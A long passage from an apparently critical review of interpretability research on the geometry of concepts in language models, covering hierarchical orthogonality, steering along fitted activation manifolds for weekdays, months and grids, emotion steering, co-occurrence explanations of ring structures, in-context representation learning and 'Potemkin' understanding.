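The sharpest dispute over controls concerns hierarchies, such as a bird being an animal and an animal being an organism. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for these in the vectors that a model's last matrix assigns to tokens. Their theory starts from the premise that pushing a hidden state along the direction for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of bird and mammal words. The vector for "animal" must then be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal". It must also be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", so that each level of the hierarchy adds a component in a new direction.

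The theory also implies that a set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a polytope, a flat-sided solid with one category at each corner. Park and colleagues tested both ideas on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

Before measuring angles, the researchers whitened the token vectors by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in every direction. Whitening can change angles without changing any output, as the earlier shear of the violin, cello and hammer states did, so the right angles depend on the choice to whiten.

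*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, objects that the same patterns turn up almost everywhere. When its researchers reran the original code on emotions, joy and sadness were roughly at right angles, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects gave the same right angles and polytopes, as did animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

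High dimensions explain much of this. The cosine between two random vectors of n numbers averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02, so even unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Polytopes arise even more easily, since a few points in a space that large almost always form the corners of one.

The paper illustrates the point with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Suppose that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

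blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The meaningless hierarchy passes the test exactly. (The paper adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, but averaging matches Park and colleagues' definition and supports the paper's argument.)

The zero appears because token a counts towards both concepts. If the researcher estimates "blegg" from b and c alone, the result is 0 − 1/2 and the right angle disappears. A fairer test would use different words for the broad concept and the narrow one. Park and colleagues ran such controls in reply to the criticism. When they sampled the words for each concept separately, the right angles disappeared for shuffled token vectors but remained for the real ones.

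They also estimated a vector for each concept from some of its words and projected the held-out words onto it, on a scale where 1 means that a word belongs to the concept and 0 means that it doesn't. For most noun concepts, the held-out words landed near 1 and random words near 0. After shuffling, the held-out words no longer landed near 1. Random sets of objects can't pass this test, even though they can form a neat polytope, because some words in a random set don't help predict the others.

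The right angle between joy and sadness may not be a mistake either. A sentence about strong feelings can make both words more likely, which is some reason for a model not to represent them as exact opposites. But the right angle means that pushing away from sadness wouldn't necessarily produce joy.

So the polytopes are very weak evidence, and the right angles count as evidence only with separately sampled words. The prediction of unseen words still counts as evidence, and other work supports it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated directions for attributes and used them to infer which concepts are subtypes of others, without access to the correct hierarchy. It beat random baselines in every domain. Its best F1 score was 77.1 out of 100, for animals in a Llama model. F1 combines the share of inferred relations that are correct with the share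 of true relations found.

A model might have this structure without a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) measured how often words appear near each other in text, compared with what their individual frequencies predict. This measure fell by about 70% with each step between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", while "bird" and "flower" are four.

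From this pattern alone, Nava and Wyart proved that the main axis separating the branches should divide broad groups, such as animals and plants, and that later axes should divide finer ones, such as birds and fish. Token vectors from Gemma-2B and vectors from word2vec, an older method like FastText, both matched this prediction far better than vectors with shuffled labels. Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve, using a formula with two adjustable numbers and no language model, also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles.

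## Changing activations to see whether the choices follow

A correlation between a model's hidden states and its choices does not show that the hidden states produce the choices, because both could have a common cause. For example, training might arrange the weekdays in a ring in the hidden states and also teach the model, through a separate mechanism, that Tuesday is the most likely alternative to Monday. The ring would then match the model's choices, but erasing it would not change any of the answers.

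Steering tests whether changing a model's activations changes its choices. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes the hidden state at one layer and token, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Any difference from the unsteered output therefore comes from that change. The researcher can add a vector v to the hidden state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, or replace the hidden state with another, such as the average state from prompts whose answer is "Friday".

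If changing the activations changes the model's choices, that alone doesn't reveal much about how its concepts are organised, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output. A map of the concepts allows a more specific prediction about which answers should appear, and in what order, as the hidden state moves from one concept to another.

### Four tasks with a known order

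Wurgaft and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B addition questions about four ordered sets, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" There were 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages.

They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32, and kept the 64 main axes of variation. Then they averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday", and fitted a smooth curve that passes through every average. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

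The researchers drew a second curve through the outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They took the square roots of the probabilities before drawing the curve, so that ordinary distance matched Hellinger distance. Distances along the two curves correlated strongly, as described in the comparison of hidden-state maps.

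### Steering along the curve

To get from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers compared two routes. The straight route mixes the two average states,

h(t) = (1 − t) h(Tuesday) + t h(Friday),

with t running from 0 to 1. The curved route mixes the two positions along the curve instead, so it passes through Wednesday and Thursday. The researchers inserted 50 states from each route into 16 randomly chosen questions and averaged the outputs.

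Probability moved steadily from one day to the next on the curved route, but on the straight route it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight routes, tokens unrelated to the task had a higher combined probability than any single answer.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers took the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve,

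−ln Σ √(p(k) q(k)),

and added it up over the 50 points. The four seasons from the section on building a map show how this works. An output split evenly between spring and summer lies about 0.02 from a curve through the four seasons, because the curve passes between those two. An output split evenly between spring and autumn lies about 0.40 away.

| Task | Total deviation, curved route | Total deviation, straight route | R² of route found from outputs | R² of straight route |
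|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight route deviated about 2.8 times as much as the curved route. For weekdays, though, the deviation averaged over the 50 points was only 0.007 for the curved route and 0.019 for the straight one, so even the straight route stayed near the output curve most of the time. A few points in the middle with large deviations probably account for much of the difference.

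The measure also ignores order. An output that jumped from Monday to Friday between consecutive points could still have zero deviation, since both days lie on the curve. The evidence for smooth, ordered transitions therefore comes from the paper's plots rather than these totals.

### From outputs back to hidden states

For the last two columns of the table, Wurgaft and colleagues reversed the test. They chose a route along the output curve, such as Thursday to Sunday, and had an optimiser search for hidden states that would produce those outputs. The search started on the straight line between the two average states. If the activation curve matters for behaviour, the search should move from that line towards the curve.

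It did so for all four tasks. On weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 means the route lies exactly on the activation curve. This is better evidence than the first test because the optimiser's target contained only output probabilities, not the activation curve.

However, the R² can overstate how closely the route follows the activation curve. It counts only the directions in which the curve extends, so the route could deviate in other directions without lowering the score. It also compares each point on the route with the nearest point on the curve, wherever that is.

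The outputs can't determine a single route. For weekdays, the optimiser could adjust 32 numbers at each point to match seven independent probabilities, so many different hidden states could produce them. On the other three tasks, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search from using unusually long vectors as a shortcut. The weekday search had no such penalty, and its result shows that hidden states near the curve are easy to find from the straight line, but not that they are the only ones that work.

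For ages, the R² of 0.47 leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The optimiser had the reverse problem in this case, because 32 numbers can't match 91 independent probabilities exactly except by chance.

### What the researchers put into the curves

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fitted the letter and age curves in the known order. The correlations of 0.999 for those sets therefore provide little information, because distances along two curves with the same order correlate strongly almost regardless of how the points are spaced.

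Weekdays and months are a better test. The researchers took their order from the angle of each average state in the two main axes of variation, so the calendar order there is a finding. The spacing also matters more on a small ring. Suppose the gaps between the seven days alternate 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 on one ring and 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 on the other. Measured the shorter way round, the 21 distances correlate at only 0.77. The reported correlation of 0.99 for weekdays thus suggests that the gaps between them really are similar in the hidden states and the outputs. (The researchers' own figure also includes distances to interpolated points, four between each pair of days, which makes the sample look larger than seven days can justify.)

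A more basic problem with the steering test is that the curve passes exactly through the average state for each answer. If a researcher overwrites a hidden state near the end of the network with the average "Wednesday" state, the model should answer "Wednesday" regardless of how the states for the other days are arranged. A route through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday will then produce those four answers in turn, because the researchers put those averages on the route.

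The same would probably happen with "gravel", "invoice", "Tuesday" and "elbow". Following a curve through their average states in that order should produce the four words in sequence, while a straight line from "gravel" to "elbow" would tend to miss the middle two. The output curve, drawn in the same order, would make the curved route look natural. The paper doesn't report a control with a scrambled order, so its comparison with straight lines can't distinguish a real ring from a list of answers joined by a spline.

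The parts of the curve between the averages are more informative, since the researchers didn't fit it to any data there. But Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text produces almost no hidden states in those gaps. A simple test would be to fit the curve without Wednesday, then check whether "Wednesday" still appears between Tuesday and Thursday.

### A grid learned from the prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues also used relations that the model can't have learned in training. They assigned ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. After enough of these words, the model predicted neighbours of the current word on the grid.

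The hidden states formed a curved sheet that preserved the layout. Distances along this sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a matching sheet fitted to the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances between hidden states. For a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

Steering along one direction of the grid sheet moved the predictions horizontally with little vertical change, and steering along the other moved them vertically with little horizontal change. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump between the endpoints. Because the nouns' positions were arbitrary, text statistics from training can't explain this arrangement. But the researchers fitted both sheets using the true grid coordinates, and again didn't run a scrambled-order comparison. Fitting a sheet to wrongly assigned coordinates would show how much of the smooth steering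 effect comes from the fitting.

In a smaller experiment on confidence in the same paper, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, and it became less certain as the numbers grew. They grouped the questions by the size of the number added, and the average states formed a stack of rings, one for each group. Steering round a ring moved the answer through the weekdays in order, and the outputs were more spread out on the rings for larger numbers.

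That suggests that the position around the ring determines the choice and the level in the stack determines the confidence. To confirm this, a researcher would have to move a hidden state from one ring to another while keeping the day the same, and check whether only the confidence changed. The paper reports steering around the rings but not from one ring to another.

In the paper's remaining experiment, on a small network that predicts video of a car on a hill, distances along the two curves correlated at 0.996. This adds less evidence than such a high correlation normally would, because the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions from the hidden state's distance to points on the activation curve, which made a close match almost inevitable.

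### Reruns and objections

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks at layer 28 and found almost no difference between the curved and straight routes. On weekdays the average deviations were 0.1011 and 0.1014. The curved route did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

Neither route steered the model properly on weekdays, so comparing them can't show which is better, even though the result looks like a failed replication when taken alone. A day of the week was the most probable token at only 4% to 5% of the points along the routes, and the target day was the most probable at 29% of the endpoints.

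Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 main components of the hidden state on the curved route, but replaced the whole state on the straight route. The difference they found between the routes could therefore have come from how much of the state they replaced. Oozeer and colleagues replaced only the 64 components on both routes, which is a fairer comparison in principle.

That explanation probably fails for weekdays. The hidden states of 49 questions can differ from their average in at most 48 directions, so 64 components would capture everything that varies between them. Replacing those components would amount to replacing the whole state. The same goes for the 48 questions about letters. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each weekday question, 1,029 prompts in all, so their 64 components could leave out much more of the variation. This may be why their steering was so weak.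 Settling the question would require replacing the whole state on both routes, with the same prompts.

The blog post *Single Token Geometry 04* makes a more theoretical objection. It argues that the fitted curves are only traces of the computation, and that the paper neither defines the manifold producing them nor gives a mathematical reason for the hidden states and outputs to match. The post promotes a rival theory, Deep Manifold, which its author says would predict the match.

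*Single Token Geometry 04* reports that Goodfire, the company behind the original study, answered one of these points on social media by saying that manifolds are surfaces that look like flat space close up. This is the standard definition, but it doesn't explain why a curve through seven averages should count as something the model uses. Still, the objection affects the interpretation more than the data. A curve can help predict what an intervention will do even if nobody has a theory of where the curve comes from, and the post offers no experiment in which its own theory predicts a different result.

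### Close to the output

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the match striking because the two geometries "need not align at all". That is true in general, as the section on output probabilities showed, but the match is less surprising at layer 28 of 32. By then, with only a few layers left, the model has usually worked out its answer, and the hidden state at the last token mainly has to produce the right probabilities.

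Some of the failures of straight-line steering also follow from softmax. At the last layer, the midpoint between two hidden states favours words that are fairly likely after both prompts, like "the" in the Paris and Berlin example. One would expect this effect to produce the off-target tokens that Goodfire shows in its weekday demonstration, with or without a ring. Layer 28 isn't the last layer, so the argument is only approximate there.

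Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose a late layer to make sure the model had finished computing the concept, and they list manipulating intermediate steps as future work. Their results therefore concern how the model turns a finished answer into probabilities, not how it found the answer. Feucht and colleagues' work on month addition and the stepwise changes that Gupta and colleagues found at an earlier layer both suggest that the smooth loop may matter only near the end of the computation.

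In Cacioli's number experiments, too, pushes in early layers had larger effects than pushes in the layers where the map looked clearest. If a model used its map only to express the answer, a late intervention could still work and an early one could fail. To test whether the map also helps to choose the answer, a researcher has to steer the hidden states for the items in the question before the model has compared them.

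### Emotions and genres in stories

Bigelow and colleagues applied steering to concepts with no obvious order. They gave short stories to an instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which rated each story after every sentence for six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. It also rated the stories for six genres and, as a control, six arbitrary concepts.

The researchers collected the sentences rated highest for each concept. They compressed the ratings into one low-dimensional map and the hidden states into another, and marked the average position of each concept's sentences on both. They recorded the hidden states when the model had read only the story, without a question about emotions.

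Distances on the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. Distances between emotions on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with those on a map from human ratings of how pleasant and intense emotions are.

Six concepts make only 15 pairs, so these correlations are very uncertain. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.92 would run from 0.77 to 0.97. The paper reports p < .001, but a permutation test with six concepts can't give a p-value below 1/720, or about .0014.

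The control is more worrying, since the arbitrary concepts still gave a correlation of 0.71, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.90 on the same assumption. This is probably because both maps place the concepts using the same sentences. If many of the saddest sentences are also among the angriest, sadness and anger will be close together on both maps, regardless of how the model organises emotions. If so, the evidence for a shared structure is the difference between 0.71 and about 0.9, and 15 pairs are too few to measure that difference well.

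Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings in new stories, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts. So the hidden states contained information about the ratings whether or not the concepts formed an orderly group.

The researchers then steered the model as it processed its input, using either the weights of a probe or the average hidden state of examples with a concept minus the average of contrasting examples. The difference of averages worked at a single layer, but the researchers had to apply the probe's weights across seven layers at once because later layers corrected a change made at only one.

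If pushing the activations along a probe's direction at one layer has no effect, the model may still use the property and may hold the information elsewhere and restore it at a later layer.

Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances on the ratings map partly predicted how far each effect would spread, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. For the arbitrary concepts, steering had less effect on the target and more on everything else.

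Here a map made from a model's outputs predicts the result of changing its hidden states, which is close to what the third claim in the opening section requires. But the p-value of .01 reported for genres is consistent with a calculation over 36 pairs, which would include each genre's effect on itself. Those effects are large and the distance from a genre to itself is zero, so including them would strengthen the correlation. Overlap between the examples may also contribute to the correlation. If the sad examples tend to be angry as well, the sadness vector will contain some anger, and pushing along it will raise both ratings even if the model represents the two emotions separately. Using examples matched for anger would help rule this out.

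### A bell curve in the next token

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used numbers, which have natural halfway points, unlike weekdays. They gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that bell curve. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read its whole belief from one set of probabilities.

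As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states traced a curved line. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 produced another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. The outputs formed similar curves.

The model's belief also changed sensibly when the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700. The mean of the model's output soon followed. The spread of the output widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, as one would expect if the model was temporarily uncertain about the distribution of the numbers.

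The researchers then steered last-layer hidden states from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they moved the states in a straight line, the output had far too large a spread when its mean reached 500. When they followed a curve through the average states for the means in between, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Steering in a straight line therefore changed both the model's best guess and its confidence in that guess. A researcher who looked only at the most probable number would have missed the change in confidence.

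Sarfati and colleagues attribute the extra spread to leaving the curved surface. The arithmetic of softmax makes this less simple than it sounds. If the logits were a linear function of the hidden state, the halfway state would have the average of the two sets of logits. For two ideal bell curves with standard deviation σ, that average is

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4σ²) = −(x − 500)² / (2σ²) − 200² / (2σ²).

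The last term is the same for every x, so softmax removes it, leaving a bell curve around 500 with exactly the same spread. In this ideal case, the straight route would be perfect.

The extra spread must then come from some departure from the ideal. The model rescales its last hidden state before it computes the logits, which breaks the linearity. Its probabilities for distant numbers may also be too high. If each curve's log probability levelled off at 5 below its peak instead of continuing to fall, 300 would be 0.61 times as probable as 500 at the halfway state, rather than 0.14 times. As with the ring of seasons, the result depends on the options with the lowest probabilities.

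This experiment is a fairer test of a curve than the one with weekdays, because a mean of 450 is as natural as a mean of 500 and ordinary prompts can produce the hidden states in between. But it covers only one kind of belief in a small model, and the researchers knew the shape beforehand.

### Concepts of unknown shape

Violins, cellos and hammers have no natural order, like that of the calendar, to guide a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on known relations between the items, and that their tasks were simple because the possible answers were the concepts themselves. They leave more abstract cases, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests, for later work.

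Oozeer and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require knowing the order of the answers in advance. They trained a small network to map hidden states into a space where the distances between them matched the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs, then searched for the shortest paths through that space. Training required a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no labels for individual prompts.

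On weekdays, the target day was the most probable token at the end of 76% of these routes, compared with 29% for the fitted curve. The average deviation fell to 0.0085. The method also did better than the curve on months. On letters and ages, it reached the target more strongly than the curve but by a less natural route. On ages, its deviation was 0.53, compared with 0.21 for the curve.

On ages, the routes also passed through only 14% of the expected ages in between, while the fitted curve, which had been given the order, passed through 95%. So the learned map didn't recover the order of ages, the longest list, when the researchers didn't supply it. The comparison is imperfect, as Oozeer and colleagues point out, because the new method replaced the whole hidden state while the curve replaced only 64 components.

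For the violin question, the forced-choice map could replace the calendar. A researcher could build the map from one set of questions and use it to predict how a push from violin towards drum would change the logit differences on another set. The model's answers about guitars and trumpets should then shift by different amounts, depending on where the map places those instruments. The test would again need random pushes and a map with shuffled names as controls. Building the map without some of the instruments would also avoid the problem with the weekday curve, which was almost certain to pass through Wednesday.

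## Other explanations for an orderly pattern

Months form a loop in the hidden states of large language models, but also in much simpler programs that only track which words appear near each other. An orderly arrangement of concepts can arise in several ways, some of which don't require the model to use those concepts.

### Loops from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a regularity in English text. Once we adjust for how common each word is, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January appears near February about as often as July appears near August.

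Methods such as word2vec turn these counts into vectors. In effect, they start from a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

M(i,j) = ln[ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

which is positive if the words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. The vectors keep the main axes of this table.

The four seasons illustrate where the loop comes from. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites. After centring, the two strongest axes have equal eigenvalues of 0.8. One runs from spring to autumn and the other from summer to winter. Spring is then at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). Word counts alone therefore produce a ring in calendar order.

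The same happens with any table in which the entries depend only on the number of steps round a loop, because the axes of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with time. In that case, the size of the n-th wave for a long list of evenly spaced words is

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly the fall-off happens and the whole loop is 2 units long. With σ = 1, the first wave has a size of 0.43 and the second 0.22. The first completes one cycle per year and produces the circle, while the faster ones add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve. The predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of large language models.

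The researchers then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which has other meanings), because their co-occurrence with other words also reflects the seasons. For example, "ski" turns up more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

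Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same ring in a small network that compresses a list of the words in a passage and then reconstructs the list. The ring saves space because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When the researchers gave the network more room, the months moved towards right angles to each other and the ring faded, though Roman numerals kept their order for longer. So the shape depends on how tightly the network has to compress the list, as well as on the text.

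### Whether the origin matters

Wurgaft and colleagues cite both studies and still treat the geometry as conceptual. These positions are consistent, because explaining how a structure got into a model doesn't show that it isn't conceptual. The counts have a seasonal pattern because people ski in winter and write about it. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the time of year is a hidden variable that makes some words more likely and others less likely, and a network that recovers this variable has learned something about seasons. People also learn the order of the months largely from words.

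If word counts produce a ring whether or not the model ever uses it, though, finding a ring is only weak evidence that the model does. A table of word2vec vectors, for example, contains the ring but does nothing with it. A behavioural map should therefore be compared with a map built from word counts, to see what the behavioural map predicts beyond the other. Schiekiera and colleagues' FastText map comes from word statistics of this kind, and its correlation with the hidden states was less than half that of forced choice. Simple co-occurrence, at least as FastText summarises it, doesn't account for the whole match between forced choice and the hidden states.

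Prieto and colleagues suggest another way to separate the two. They distinguish presence-coding features, which record that something is there (the word "March", for example), from value-coding features, which hold a quantity that the network uses in calculations. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence couldn't arrange them on a map, but the network still developed one. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

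| What the researchers kept | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, and the network develops circular representations for it. The middle row is more informative because it tests the circle alone. If the answers stay correct when only the circle remains, the circle must contain what the calculation needs. Erasing the directions that distinguish March from April would damage answers about months even if their circular order played no part.

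A cleaner test for a language model is to give familiar words an order that they don't have in ordinary text. David and Fomin did this by rearranging the days of the week, and Gemma-31B's hidden states followed the new order. Training text can't have supplied that order directly, but the prompt did, which allows a different explanation.

### Maps built by the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how far a prompt can rearrange a model's hidden states in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave the model a list of the words visited in a random walk, a task that Wurgaft and colleagues later used for steering. As the list got longer, Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states came to reflect the layout of the grid instead of the words' usual relations.

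To measure this, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ |h(i) − h(j)|²,

summed over pairs of words that are neighbours on the grid. It falls as neighbours' hidden states become more alike. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at continuing the walk.

When the weekdays were arranged on a ring in scrambled order, their normal order stayed in the two main axes of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order well. A researcher who plotted only the first two axes would have seen a ring in the normal weekday order, which had little to do with the task.

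*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation than the model building a map and consulting it. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this rule gives valid steps without a map. Switching off these heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

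Park and colleagues considered copying as an explanation. If the model needs to have seen a word only once to continue from it, the chance that it can do so after a context of l words is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, where n is the number of different words. With 50 words, that is 64% after 50 steps and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which doesn't match this curve or the one for two sightings. This rules out perfect recall after one or two examples, but not a copying circuit that needs more repetitions.

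Copying could even produce the grid as a by-product. The first step of an induction circuit copies information about the previous word into each word's hidden state. Suppose that four words, A to D, are arranged in a line, and a random walk moves between neighbours. Their vectors start 1.41 apart from one another, and each word adds half of the previous word's vector to its own. Averaged over a long walk, neighbours end up 0.94 to 1.12 apart, words two steps apart 1.46, and the two ends 1.58. The distances between the hidden states then reflect the arrangement of the words, even though the model has not used that arrangement.

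In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a task they couldn't solve by copying. After the walk, they showed the models examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two rows down" and asked them to apply it to a new word. The walk never jumps two rows, so the models need to know the layout. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters got about 40% right on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some got more than 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle.

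Even 40% may overstate their ability, because the six examples and the question use up 13 of the 16 words, and guessing among the remaining three would score 33%.

The models also struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply, although their hidden states reflected the grid just as well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may well do better.

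A single question about violins is too short to produce a map in this way. The risk is greater when a researcher asks hundreds of questions in one conversation, because the model can follow the pattern of its own earlier answers. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this, and a map that stays the same across unrelated prompts is unlikely to come from any one of them.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

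A map can also be accurate for the kind of question used to produce it but not for other kinds. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that could define a concept could also apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

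Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake with every haiku. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in ways that people don't could still answer them all correctly.

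In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, their error score was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. The classification score is the error rate doubled, so that 1 means guessing, and 0.55 means about 28% of the answers were wrong.

The researchers also had models produce an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate query. On the same doubled scale, disagreement ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a further test, models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The average score was 0.62, which the researchers call a lower bound on misunderstanding.

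That is only a lower bound if every slip counts as a misunderstanding. Someone who understands a concept but slips on 10% of answers and 10% of gradings will disagree with themselves 18% of the time. Their score would be 0.36, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The two automatic tests also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least consistent about their own examples but did better than average on the grading test. o3-mini was the most consistent about its own examples but scored 0.66 on grading, where higher is worse. The tests can't both be good measures of how coherent a model's concepts are.

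Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a definition is too easy a keystone. When they also required correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten more questions correctly, and a respondent who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The second objection is that people might fail these tasks too. They reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but a human score on the same questions would have been much better evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

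The basic worry still applies despite these criticisms, because a forced-choice map also comes from a single kind of task. If "violin" and "cello" are close on the map because of how the model organises instruments, the model should also tend to confuse them when it sorts instruments into families or identifies them from descriptions. If its mistakes on those tasks are unrelated to the distances on the map, the map shows only how the model answers forced-choice questions.

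### One picture from two networks

A model might pass every task and still have disordered internals. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which proposes the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. Their main evidence comes from a picture of a skull on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image is the complete output of a small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour. The researchers used gradient descent, the usual method, to train a second network with the same layout of neurons to draw the same skull.

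The two networks produce practically identical pictures but differ internally. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, the two halves match only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture.

The difference between the two networks remained when the researchers plotted the main axes of variation and when they changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because a rotation can scramble the individual neurons without losing any structure, so the second network might have looked tidy along different axes.

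Neither network is a language model, and each had to learn only one picture. People had also selected the bred network's ancestors over many generations, and people like symmetry. A network with millions of different outputs benefits more from reusing its parts, and the paper accepts that more data might lead to such reuse.

The paper's evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 managed both, which could mean that it has one procedure for adding or several with better coverage. The paper also cites work on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network's hidden states contained the position on the board, but the network updated them with a large collection of local rules.

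Other evidence points to reuse rather than fracture. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes this machinery as a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. Fracture is evidently not universal, so researchers have to check each concept for it.

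More forced-choice questions won't settle the matter. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still differ when we intervene. A researcher could intervene by training a model on a new fact about violins in one format, then asking about it in several others. If the model has one shared concept of a violin, its answers should reflect the fact in every format, and its answers about hammers should stay the same. If the concept is fractured, the model may give the new fact only in the format used in training. If the concept is entangled with others, answers to unrelated questions may change.

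### Realists, deflationists and causal roles

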